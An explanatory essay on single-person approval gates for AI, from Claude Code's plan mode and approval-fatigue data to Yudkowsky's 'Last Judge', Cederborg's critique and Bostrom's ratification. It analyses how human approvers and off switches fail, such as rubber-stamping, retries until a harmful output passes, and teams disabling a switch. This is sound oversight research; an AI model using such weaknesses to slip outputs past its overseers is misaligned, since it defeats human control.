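# Single-approver vetoes over an AI's output, and their limits

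## How one person's yes or no filters an AI's output

A single-approver veto is a way of overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) in which one designated person must approve its output before anyone uses it. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has a small version of this in its plan mode. When a programmer asks for a software change in this mode, the AI reads the files, runs a few commands to explore the code, and writes a plan. According to *permission modes*, a page of the tool's documentation, edits to the code normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. If the user picks "No, keep planning" instead, the AI works on another plan.

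The programmer here is the single approver, the one person whose yes the output needs. The point where the plan waits for her decision is a gate. A veto is only the power to halt an output, not to change it or choose a different one. Plan mode gives the programmer more than a veto, since she can rewrite the plan in a text editor or tell the AI what to alter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines real-time oversight just as broadly, as halting, modifying or overriding single outputs, and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. A radiologist with only a veto could refuse the report, but the patient would then have none. Some proposals for very powerful AI still give the approver only a veto. In the best known, the "Last Judge" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004, one person looks at an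 AI's predicted final outcome and answers only yes or no.

An approver can make two kinds of error. A false approval is a yes to an output she should have stopped, and a false veto is a no to an output that people should have been able to use. How much damage these errors do depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are harmful before anyone checks them.

### In the loop and on the loop

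People who write about oversight often say that a human should be "in the loop", a phrase that covers two quite different arrangements. In an early attempt to separate them, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody commands the weapon or can override it.

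Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the distinction in terms of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default and she has the power to prevent, modify or override the result. They locate the break on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 of that scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux see a change of kind, from a gate to a switch. (The word "veto" fits both positions, because withholding a necessary yes halts an output as surely as pressing a stop button does.)

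A gate and a switch differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the approver at a gate falls asleep, every output waits, which produces false vetoes. If the person at a switch falls asleep, every output goes through, and the harmful ones are false approvals. A single-approver veto like plan mode's is a gate, so in principle it fails in the safer direction.

One person may have to approve some of an AI's decisions and only be able to override others. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for her to intervene. So whether the car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant.

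An approval gate can lose its value through bad timing or habit, even while it remains in place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, points out that an AI that asks permission after taking an irreversible step has only notified its user. Approval can also become a habit. Baum and Laux count a person who must click "approve" for every decision as in the loop even if she never reads what she approves, but they deny that she is overseeing anything. The gate then behaves like a switch that nobody is watching, so it no longer has an advantage over a switch when the approver is inattentive.

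### One large decision or thousands of small ones

Whether habit sets in depends largely on how often the approver must decide. A one-time gate covers a single momentous output, while a routine gate, by far the more common kind, covers a stream of small ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million actions by AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though both figures are estimates because an AI model classified the actions. Most mistakes at a routine gate are therefore repairable.

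In the same study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the AI more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the AI and stepping in when needed (on the loop), and the extra interruptions suggest that at least some of them were still watching.

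Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the AI's plans. Plans arrive less often, cover more, and give users something to read, so users may give plans closer scrutiny. These figures do not measure how well people catch danger, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, and most single commands probably deserve approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect repeated prompts with "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

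A one-time gate largely avoids this fatigue, but nobody can measure how well its approver performs. At a routine gate, testers can plant harmful outputs, count how many the approver stops, and retrain or replace her if she stops too few. At a one-time gate, her error rates and the base rate of harmful outputs are guesses about a single event, and there are no later outputs to show whether the guesses were bad.

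### What a yes is worth

Suppose an approver stops 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly stops 10% of acceptable ones. How good a filter this is depends on what share of the outputs reaching the approver are harmful.

Suppose one person reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. She stops 45 of the harmful outputs and approves 5. Of the 950 acceptable outputs, she approves 855 and wrongly stops 95. Her review reduces the share of harmful outputs from 5% to about 0.6% (5 of the 860 she approves), but it also blocks 95 useful ones.

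If 900 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and the approver still judges 90% of each kind correctly, she stops 810 harmful outputs and approves the other 90. She also approves 90 of the 100 acceptable outputs. Half of the outputs she approves are therefore harmful, even though her error rate on each kind hasn't changed.

In general, write b for the base rate, f for the share of harmful outputs that she approves and v for the share of acceptable outputs that she vetoes. The harmful share of what she approves is then

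b × f / (b × f + (1 − b) × (1 − v)).

The calculation is simpler in odds. An approval multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by f / (1 − v), which for this approver is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. Odds of 1 to 19 (the 5% case) become 1 to 171, and odds of 9 to 1 (the 90% case) become 1 to 1. The factor of nine depends on her skill, but the starting odds depend on the AI. To reduce the share of harmful outputs among those she approves in the 90% case to one in twenty, which was the rate in the 5% case before any checking, she would have to catch about 99.5% of the harmful outputs while still passing nine tenths of the good ones.

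The 90% catch rate is a high estimate for a routine gate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

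If the testers refused 13.6% of harmful commands and 3% of harmless ones, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts overall, the formula shows that their approvals would lower the harmful share only from 5% to about 4.5%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace the human prompts by default. A programmer guarding her own files may well be more careful, but she would have to be far more careful to reach the 90% in the worked example. The automated check, a second AI model that reviews each action, stopped 89% of the same commands. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may explain part of the gap between the testers and the automated check.

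The number of outputs matters as well as the rates. In the 5% case with the good approver, 0.5% of outputs are harmful and get through. Over 1,000 outputs, that means five expected harmful releases and a more than 99% chance of at least one. This is tolerable for a command that deletes a scratch file. If any one of the thousand could do permanent damage, the chance of at least one harmful release is the relevant figure, not the reassuring 0.6%.

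### Why a veto can only select

Suppose an approver makes no false approvals or false vetoes, and the AI makes one proposal, which has a 90% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, she vetoes it and nothing happens. That is useful if doing nothing is acceptable, but it doesn't give her a good plan, because a veto contains no information about what to do instead. If the AI never offers an acceptable output, even a perfect approver can only keep refusing.

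A veto therefore narrows a set of proposals that somebody else has drawn up. It cannot add to the set or rank the proposals in it. If the first acceptable proposal is mediocre, the approver must either release it or give it up for an unknown successor. The obvious remedy is to let the AI try again after each no, which is what most people would do with a refused plan and what "No, keep planning" does. This works with a perfect approver. Three tries give a 27% chance of at least one acceptable proposal, ten tries give 65%, and harmful output never gets out.

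If the approver makes mistakes, retries also give harmful outputs more chances to be approved. In the earlier 90% case, with the approver who errs 10% of the time in each direction, there is a 9% chance on each try that the output is harmful and she approves it (0.9 × 0.1), a 9% chance that it is acceptable and she approves it (0.1 × 0.9), and an 82% chance that she says no. If the AI proposes again after each no, and we assume for the moment that each proposal and each of her errors is independent of earlier ones, a second try happens 82% of the time, a third 67% of the time, and so on. Each try has the same 9% risk that she approves a harmful output.

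| Tries allowed | Harmful output released | Acceptable output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% | 55% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An output she approves has a 50% chance of being harmful, whether she approves it on the first try or the fortieth. Retries lower the chance that she approves nothing, shown in the last column. Most of the protection in the single-try case came from the 82% chance of that outcome, and retrying until she says yes removes that protection.

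Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the general formula in a study of language models that attempt a problem several times while an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each attempt. If a is the chance that one attempt is both correct and accepted, s the chance that it is accepted at all, and N the number of attempts, then the chance of ending with a correct answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

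The first factor is the share of passing attempts that are correct, and the second is the chance that anything passes. For harmful releases, a is instead the chance that an output is harmful and accepted. Then a is 0.09 and s is 0.18, so the ceiling a / s is the 50% in the table. In the 5% case, the ceiling is 0.6%, and a single try already releases harm 0.5% of the time. Retries therefore add little harm when the AI is mostly good, but people are most tempted to retry when it isn't.

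Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in practice. They had language models keep writing programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, however many tries they had.

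However, a more capable AI may also raise the false-approval rate. Iyengar measured how often a wrong program passes the tests, and on three programming benchmarks this rate rose with the capability of the model that wrote the program. The effect may not carry over from software tests to human approvers. If it does, a more capable AI lowers the base rate of bad outputs but raises the false-approval rate, and the arithmetic above overstates how well the gate works because it changes one rate while holding the other fixed.

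### When the tries are not independent

An AI's repeated tries at the same problem often have similar results. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small language model solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give a figure of 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems however often it tries. AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other, too. On a related benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

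How much this matters for a veto depends on whether it is the AI or the approver that behaves the same way on every try. Suppose that the 90% describes uncertainty about the AI itself, so that nine such AIs in ten produce only harmful plans and the tenth produces only good ones, while the approver's mistakes are fresh each time. Three tries then release a harmful output 24% of the time, slightly more than before. An unlimited number releases one 90% of the time, because she will eventually approve a bad AI's plan by mistake. A yes is also less reassuring the more refusals come before it. After one no and then a yes, the odds that the output is harmful are 9 to 1, the same as before she looked at anything, because the first refusal was evidence that the AI was bad.

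At the other extreme, the AI resubmits the same plan and the approver reacts the same way every time, so retries change nothing and the risk stays at 9%. Assuming independence gives a figure between the two extremes, and that 50% is not a reliable forecast. Dependence between attempts can also help. A programmer who explains her refusal may get a better second plan, but then she is supplying advice as well as a veto.

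The best number of tries to allow depends on how bad a false approval is compared with how good a correct one is. In the independent 90% case, each further try is as likely to release a harmful output as an acceptable one, so if the harm outweighs the benefit, the best number is zero. In the 5% case, each try is 171 times as likely to release an acceptable output as a harmful one, so the AI is worth consulting unless the harm is more than 171 times the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues ran this comparison on real programs, setting the harm from a wrong program that passes the tests at up to eight times the benefit of a right one. Even when they treated computing time as free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for a weak model it could be zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that passes late is more likely to be wrong than one that passes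 early.

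## The Last Judge proposal

The Last Judge is part of a plan for an AI far more intelligent than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) assumed that programmers could make such an AI pursue any goal they chose, and asked which goal they should choose. He distrusted short lists of moral principles because the programmers could easily get one wrong and might never be able to take it back. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would work out what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B, his decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. The AI would correct for mistaken moral beliefs as well as factual ones, for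 everyone alive, and act where the corrected wishes agree.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. If the extrapolated humans wanted the AI to replace itself with something else, or to shut itself down, it would do so. CEV therefore has a kind of veto built in, and the Last Judge is an outside check in case that veto fails. He has since become more cautious about the whole plan. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article he was still adding to in 2023, describes CEV as much too hard for anyone's first advanced AI and recommends starting with one that carries out limited tasks.

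### One look and one bit

An AI could run exactly as designed and still harm people if the design was a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore considered letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they started anything they couldn't stop. Alternatively, they could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0.

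Yudkowsky left much of the arrangement open, including how long the judge may look and what she looks at. It is hard to say what she should look at, because CEV doesn't predict one definite future. He described the AI as extrapolating a spread of possibilities, and he wanted it to keep options open wherever humanity's course depended on choices people had not yet made. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the AI researcher Bill Hibbard doubted that a single collective volition would hold across such a spread. He also objected to the idea of a "final" human future, because history has always left room for further change, and he preferred a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. A judge might have to look at a sample of possible futures, or at the rules people would live under, and either would be harder to judge than a single definite future.

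In one passage of Yudkowsky's paper, the Last Judge only checks that the AI's answer makes sense, but in another she faces a moral dilemma. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gives every individual their own extrapolated wish, babies included. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult, so the AI might turn babies into a strange kind of super-infant. The judge would see the weeping parents, read the AI's scholarly justifications, and have to decide whether to shut it down. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of them wrong.

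It is also a little unclear whether the AI must wait for the judge's approval. Yudkowsky often describes her as having an off switch, which suggests that the AI goes ahead unless she stops it. In a reply to a critic, though, he writes that the Last Judge has to say yes first. The second reading is more natural, because he did not want anyone to start the AI irrevocably before some process had verified it.

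Yudkowsky was not sure that this process needed a human judge, and he left the question to later theory. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Here, that means the AI must first prove significantly better than the programmers at checking whether an AI like itself works sensibly. Even after that, a human who checks less well than the AI can still be useful if she makes different mistakes, as a person who has to live in the future in question probably would. Yudkowsky also called the role "nontrivial to set up safely" and wanted many safeguards around it, mainly because anyone who sees the outcome may want to change it. He wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

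### An off switch but no steering wheel

That temptation is why the judge gets only one bit. Yudkowsky thought that the programmers of the first superintelligent AI would be ordinary people with no right to a larger say in the future than anyone else. If they adjusted a running CEV until they liked the result, they would be taking over the world, even if they did it for everyone's good. But he also thought they had no duty to build something they found repellent, and could decline to take part or halt work they had already begun. He summed this up as a rule that permitted off switches but forbade steering wheels. The programmers could decide for themselves whether to use the off switch, put it to a vote of the team, or leave the decision to a Last Judge.

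A selfish or foolish judge can do less harm with a veto than with the power to steer the AI toward any future she can describe. She can block a good future, but she cannot replace it with one of her own design, because she can choose only between the world as it is and whatever the AI derived from everybody's wishes.

The arrangement is safe only if the consequences of a no are tolerable. Yudkowsky argued that until the last irrevocable decision, anyone can say no and "humanity will be no worse off than before". That is true of the act of switching the AI off, but he also believed that careless AI projects were on course to wipe out humanity by some unknown date. Hibbard similarly objected that if the AI fails to compute a reliable collective volition and therefore decides not to create superintelligent minds, nothing prevents other groups from creating them by other methods. A no from the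 judge would leave those groups just as free, so she is choosing between this AI and the next one somebody else builds, for which she has seen no predictions. If she believes the next one would be a disaster, she has a reason to approve a future that she finds merely bad.

The judge's power to stop the AI can also gradually become a power to choose the future, if the programmers redesign the AI after every veto and she keeps refusing until she sees an outcome she loves.

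### Why about three tries

Yudkowsky saw this and proposed a limit. If a design failed, the programmers could try another, for instance extrapolating from an idealised generic human, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them at least three tries in all, "three being the traditional number, in such matters", which he equated with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, which for three options is 1.58, rounded in his figure. He said one should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen options, which would be 4 bits.

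His figure counts only the choice of which design runs. The project can also end with none of them running, so three tries have four possible endings, and the judge's answers provide up to two bits of information. With one try, there are two possible endings, and the answer provides up to one bit.

Counting bits leaves out how different the options are, so it may help to measure the judge's influence by what a selfish judge could get. Suppose she cares only about her own taste, sees randomly chosen futures one at a time, cannot return to one she has refused, and prefers any of them to nothing. With one try, she gets on average a future in the middle of her own ranking. With three tries, she does best to accept the first only if it is in her top 37.5%, accept the second if it is in her top half, and otherwise take the third. On average, this gets her a future she prefers to about 70% of the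 possibilities. With sixteen tries, the figure is about 90%. Three tries give her noticeable influence, but much less than sixteen would.

Yudkowsky objected to more tries partly on grounds of fairness, and he called searching for a solution that suits oneself gerrymandering. He thought the AI could still try a few ways of extrapolating humanity's wishes, so long as it looked only for one that gave a coherent answer, searched a small set, took the first adequate one and did not force people's wishes to agree. Nobody's taste would then guide the search, and the judge would still look at the result.

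He also thought that a failed first try showed the programmers had demanded too little of themselves and needed to rethink their whole strategy. The Arbital article adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts at defining CEV, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Each rejection increases this danger of retrying, because it also teaches the programmers which flaws the judge can see.

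The limit of three is a convention that doesn't follow from the argument. A team will also find it hard to keep to this limit if it agrees with Yudkowsky, who admitted that continuing, despite cries of gerrymandering, might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish.

### The American of 1800

Yudkowsky worried mainly that the judge would say no to something good. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked, and imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but many others would be horrified that the federal government had imposed abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. All of them would have trouble with scantily clad dancers on television. He concluded that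 something about humanity's future after superintelligent AI is guaranteed to horrify us, however good that future is.

The example works best if the American of 1800 is a white citizen. An enslaved woman in Virginia might find the dancers just as shocking, but the end of slavery would give her an excellent reason to approve the year 2000 anyway. The result of the veto therefore depends on who is chosen to hold it, and the people choosing in 1800 would hardly have chosen her. Yudkowsky's criterion of tolerance and broad-mindedness is meant to deal with this, but people apply such a criterion by the standards of their own time, so a slaveholder whose neighbours considered him tolerant could have met it in 1800.

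A judge can also be horrified by a future without vetoing it. A citizen of 1800 who looked at the present long enough would see that most parents no longer bury a child, that ordinary people travel and read, and that the republic still exists. He might dislike a great deal of it and still not want to prevent it. Much depends on his instructions. If he must refuse any future that contains something horrifying, and Yudkowsky is right that every good future does, he will refuse good and bad futures alike, and his refusals will carry no information. If he must refuse only a future that is worse than having no such future at all, he might approve a good one, but he must learn to overrule his disgust.

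A judge who learns to overrule her horror may approve changes she should veto. Yudkowsky wrote that the future will shock us because things will get better, but people are also shocked when things get worse. An American of 1800 who saw the death camps of the 1940s would have been horrified, and rightly so. Yudkowsky's own list of things that might shock us includes the abandonment of private property, which a tolerant judge might well approve. But she may also approve two other items on the list, the legalisation of rape and the conversion of everyone into computer-run minds regardless of consent. In the terms of the previous section, tolerance reduces her false vetoes but increases her false approvals.

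The example of the American of 1800 also depends on hindsight. We know which parts of the year 2000 count as progress because we hold roughly the values of that year. The Last Judge would not have that hindsight. The super-infants are a fairer test of her abilities, because few readers can feel confident that they know the right answer.

### What would tell progress from disaster

The Arbital article illustrates the problem with a story about ancient Greeks who invent superintelligent AI and use CEV to give it a goal. If they look at the result, they may reject a good future because it contains no glorious deaths in combat. If they refuse to look on principle, a flaw in their work may turn the world into paperclips. But any Greek could tell, without moral insight, that a world of paperclips was a failure. A judge who checked only that there were still people, and that they were not in agony,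 would catch this kind of error and let through nearly everything that merely offended her.

Whether the modest job is enough depends on which errors are common. Yudkowsky thought crude ones were. He wrote that a badly designed AI would usually just kill everyone, and would only rarely cause the subtler misery of machines that keep people safe but take away their liberty. If he is right, a crude check covers most of the danger. The argument is weaker for a project that can already produce an intelligible forecast of humanity's future, since its programmers have presumably avoided many crude errors. The check also relies on the AI's own forecast, and an AI with a crude flaw in its goals could have one in its forecasts too.

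For subtler cases, the judge would need to know how people came to want what they want. The Arbital article proposes that a change in moral beliefs is progress if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. A judge who used this test would ask why people stopped approving of slavery, rather than whether she approves of the year 2000. She would look for what they had learned about the lives of enslaved people, for example, or which defences of slavery had been refuted. If people had instead drifted into a new opinion, or had accidentally altered their own brains, she would have grounds to refuse even a future she found pleasant.

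The test is useful, but the judge can't apply it by looking at the outcome alone. She also needs the history and the reasons, and both come from the AI whose output she is supposed to check. The super-infants also come with sage justifications from moral philosophy. She has to assess an argument herself to know whether it persuaded people because it was sound or because it was cleverly put.

How far the judge can do so depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish, so a judge could deal with it in an afternoon. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. A judge with several years and good teachers might manage this, but by then she would be a somewhat different person from the one the programmers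 had chosen. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible however patient the explanation, and would have to rely on trust. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition he did not understand, but he wanted a comprehensible reason to do so.

### The donors' veto and Bostrom's ratification

A better-informed judge would be less likely to veto a good future out of ignorance, and one way to get such a judge is to calculate what real people would decide if they knew more. In a 2010 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that he was looking favourably on adding a second veto of this kind alongside the Last Judge. It would go to extrapolated versions of the donors to his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute. The AI would combine them into one body, weighting each donor by the share of their income they had given or by some other measure of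 effort. This body could accept or refuse the whole outcome but not adjust it. The real donors would not see the outcome or take part in the decision.

The Arbital article describes a later version that gives the veto to everyone who contributed to the project. It addresses the fear that most of humanity, however much it learned, might still want a world in which people could own artificial minds as slaves. The contributors would then have built the means to something they abhorred. To prevent this, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, and the extrapolated contributors vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would, given the power, override others without caring about them. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely and the programmers rethink.

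This procedure allows two tries and has three possible endings, so the contributors have at most the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky allowed in 2004. It also protects against strategic voting. The AI removes from the contributors' reasoning any thought that they might prefer the second result, so they judge only whether the first is too horrible to allow. It also removes from everyone else's reasoning any concern about being checked. Yudkowsky saw the need for this in 2010, when he noted that CEV would otherwise have to be amended so that it did not aim for a result that only just avoids the veto. A human Last Judge is harder to protect from strategy, because no one can remove her hopes for the next try from her reasoning.

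People outside the project may still feel that donors have bought a privilege. Yudkowsky argues that the contributors are only refusing to let others use their work against them, which is the off-switch argument again. That argument is more convincing for a few programmers who can refuse to work than for a group whose computed vote on everyone's future is weighted by how much its members gave.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a loosely related idea, "ratification", among the choices that the designers of a very powerful AI must make. Ratification means that humans review the AI's plans before it carries them out. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could tell the reviewers what a "sovereign", an AI that acts in the world on its own initiative, would do if they released it. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to an earlier part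 of the book, mentions a simpler option in which the acting AI describes what it will do before doing it. A separate oracle need not share the sovereign's faults, though it may if the same team built both from the same parts.

Ratification can involve several reviewers or more than a yes-or-no verdict. Bostrom weighs its main benefit, the chance to prevent a catastrophe, against a political drawback. Sponsors may agree to an arrangement like CEV partly because none of them knows whom it will favour, and a preview could make some of them regret agreeing. The benefit seems much greater than the drawback. A project that sees a real chance of its AI destroying the world should not skip the check to keep its backers content. If the risk were tiny, the political drawback might matter more. The Last Judge's yes-or-no verdict would be one way to reduce it, since a displeased sponsor who had learned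 only the verdict would have nothing specific to demand.

### Cederborg's critique

Thomas Cederborg, a writer on AI goals, gives the most detailed criticism of these ideas in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, which considers an off switch held by an extrapolated approver. He argues that adding the switch is no reason to put off deciding which goal to give an AI, because an AI that accurately pursues a bad goal could produce something far worse than human extinction, and no version of the switch reliably prevents that. He does not argue that adding the switch is a bad idea.

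His first three reasons concern the switch itself. It may fail because of an error in building it. If the team launched the AI only because it trusted the switch, the switch helped cause the disaster. Reckless people may also remove the switch because they have found a goal that seems obviously right and nobody can find a flaw in it. The people who decide on the launch may not be the careful ones who solved the technical problems.

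In the third case, sensible people disable the switch after it has blocked launch after launch. They conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that it must be broken, and they fear that a rival team is about to launch something terrible. For example, suppose a team initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its switch is stuck on no, and expects a working switch to block about one plan in five. After the switch blocks three separate plans, the chance that it is stuck rises to 87% by Bayes' rule. If the team had instead expected a working switch to block half of its plans, the chance would be 30%. A team with more confidence in its plans therefore stops trusting the switch sooner, even though the switch is supposed to correct it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the team should give up at this point, but giving up looks dangerous when a rival seems about to launch.

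Cederborg then supposes that the switch works perfectly and nobody touches it. There are many ways to compute a "better-informed version" of a person, he argues, and no fact about the world makes any one of them correct. Designers have to choose, and their choice will contain unexamined assumptions. In his example, the designers extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is, so the procedure starts from something that resembles Steve but isn't him. The resulting mind is intelligent and knows exactly what has happened. Because it knows that it did not come from a human, it is deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything that humans have started, so it approves the launch although it sees that the AI's goal is terrible.

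Nobody else steps in. Steve does not understand what is wrong with the goal, or he would not have joined the project. The AI understands everything, but the designers' definitions, including their mistakes, determine its goal, so it has no reason to count the result as an error.

This particular mind is rather contrived, and a team could easily catch it by testing it with a plainly monstrous plan, since it approves whatever humans propose. But Cederborg's argument requires only that the extrapolated mind could differ from Steve in some attitude that affects the real decision. A mind that refused every monstrous plan in the tests and went wrong only on the real one would be much harder to detect. Nobody can estimate from a thought experiment how likely such a mind is.

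One might try to exclude such minds by requiring the extrapolated approver to endorse the procedure that produced it. Yudkowsky built a related condition into CEV, which extrapolates people as they would wish to be extrapolated. Cederborg thinks a strict requirement of this kind can do harm. He imagines that extrapolating Steve could produce a mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favours minds like Dave, since he always endorses the procedure that made him. Any reasonable extrapolation of Steve might reject a procedure that favours Daves so strongly. The requirement would then exclude those extrapolations, which could leave Dave as Steve's representative.

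The same filter can hide a flaw in the AI's goal. CEV defines its goal by extrapolating people, so the goal and the approver may rest on the same mistaken assumption. A mind that saw the mistake would rightly reject the goal, but it would also reject the procedure that had created the mind itself, and the requirement would then disqualify it. Only minds that had not noticed the mistake, or didn't care, would qualify as the approver. This is the strongest part of the critique, because a condition that designers would add as a precaution ends up selecting approvers that miss or ignore the flaw. The argument depends on the goal and the approver sharing that flaw. Designers could drop the requirement, but they would then have to rely on a mind that may object to its own existence, and Cederborg leaves open what problems that would bring.

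Extrapolating further, until the approver understands everything relevant, would not settle the matter either, because according to Cederborg there is no objectively correct distance at which to stop. More extrapolation may add insight, but it also magnifies the effect of mistaken assumptions and may produce a mind whose views the original person could not understand.

Cederborg concedes that the switch may still help, and compares it to a seatbelt. A driver who believes that a seatbelt protects her against everything would be safer without one, but a sane driver is safer with it. He also compares the switch to brakes, which prevent crashes and so can let a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash happens. A switch that stops every botched launch could similarly help designers eventually build an AI that pursues a terrible goal without error. Cederborg thinks this is the greater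 danger for an ordinary person, whom he calls Bill, if Bill has no say over how the AI adopts preferences about him. He accepts that the switch might well be good for Bill if Bill does have such a say.

### An ordinary human judge

Yudkowsky's original Last Judge was a person, so part of this critique does not apply to her. Nobody has to compute her from a theory of what a mind is, so there is no risk of getting a different being who is too polite to interfere. She also does not have to endorse an extrapolation procedure to remain the judge. The three practical failures still apply to her. The signal from her button can fail, reckless colleagues can ignore her, and sensible colleagues may decide after her third veto that she is too timid.

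Cederborg's remark that Steve would not object either weakens the case for a human judge less than it seems to. Steve fails to see the flaw in a definition, while a Last Judge looks at what the definition leads to, where the flaw can be much easier to see. Cederborg discovered a good example, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note in the Arbital article. Bostrom had proposed settling moral disagreements through an imaginary parliament, in which delegates bargain and each has a random chance of becoming dictator if they do not agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, worth 1, the expected value of not agreeing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore give the 1% almost everything in exchange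 for being left alone.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The episode supports Cederborg's central premise that an attractive goal can have a terrible flaw that capable people overlook. But although the flaw was hard to see in the parliament's rules, a person shown an accurate picture of the resulting universe, run to the taste of its cruellest 1%, would not need moral theory to reject it.

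A human judge is less likely to catch harm that takes centuries to develop or whose victims have learned to praise it. She might also refuse the year 2000 because of the dancers, the mistake that extrapolation was supposed to prevent. Designers could require approval from both Steve and his extrapolated version. Steve would stop whatever looks monstrous, and the extrapolated version, if it still cared about the same things as Steve, would stop what only a better-informed mind would notice. But two vetoes would also block every good future that offended either of them, and would still allow a bad one whose flaw Steve cannot see and his extrapolated version does not mind.

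## Keeping the rest of the team ignorant

A Last Judge who can only answer yes or no has little power to shape the future, but she knows things her colleagues would like to know. If she says no and then tells the programmers which part of the forecast she objected to, they can build the next version to suit her preferences or their own. Preventing this would require an information barrier, a rule or mechanism that keeps everyone but the approver from seeing the output or learning the reasons for the decision.

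A project might hide four things from the rest of the team: the output, the approver's reasons, her identity, and the fact that she has decided anything. It can hide some of these without the others. Scientific journals usually send authors a reviewer's reasons but not her name. A defendant, by contrast, can see the jurors but usually never learns why they convicted him.

### Who proposed a barrier

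In 2004, Yudkowsky came close to asking for a barrier between the judge and the rest of the team. His judge returns one bit, so she passes on neither the output nor her reasons. But he would also have allowed the whole team to vote instead, and people who vote on an outcome presumably know something about it.

He explained why he wanted secrecy with a thought experiment. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what advice he would give them, reasoning that he should then follow it himself. If they needed a Last Judge, he would tell them to set up a lot of safeguards so that they wouldn't discover that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they kept picturing the triumph of Islam, so that they would "not be tempted to meddle". This is a good reason to keep builders from seeing the result, but he didn't turn it into a rule about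 who may know what.

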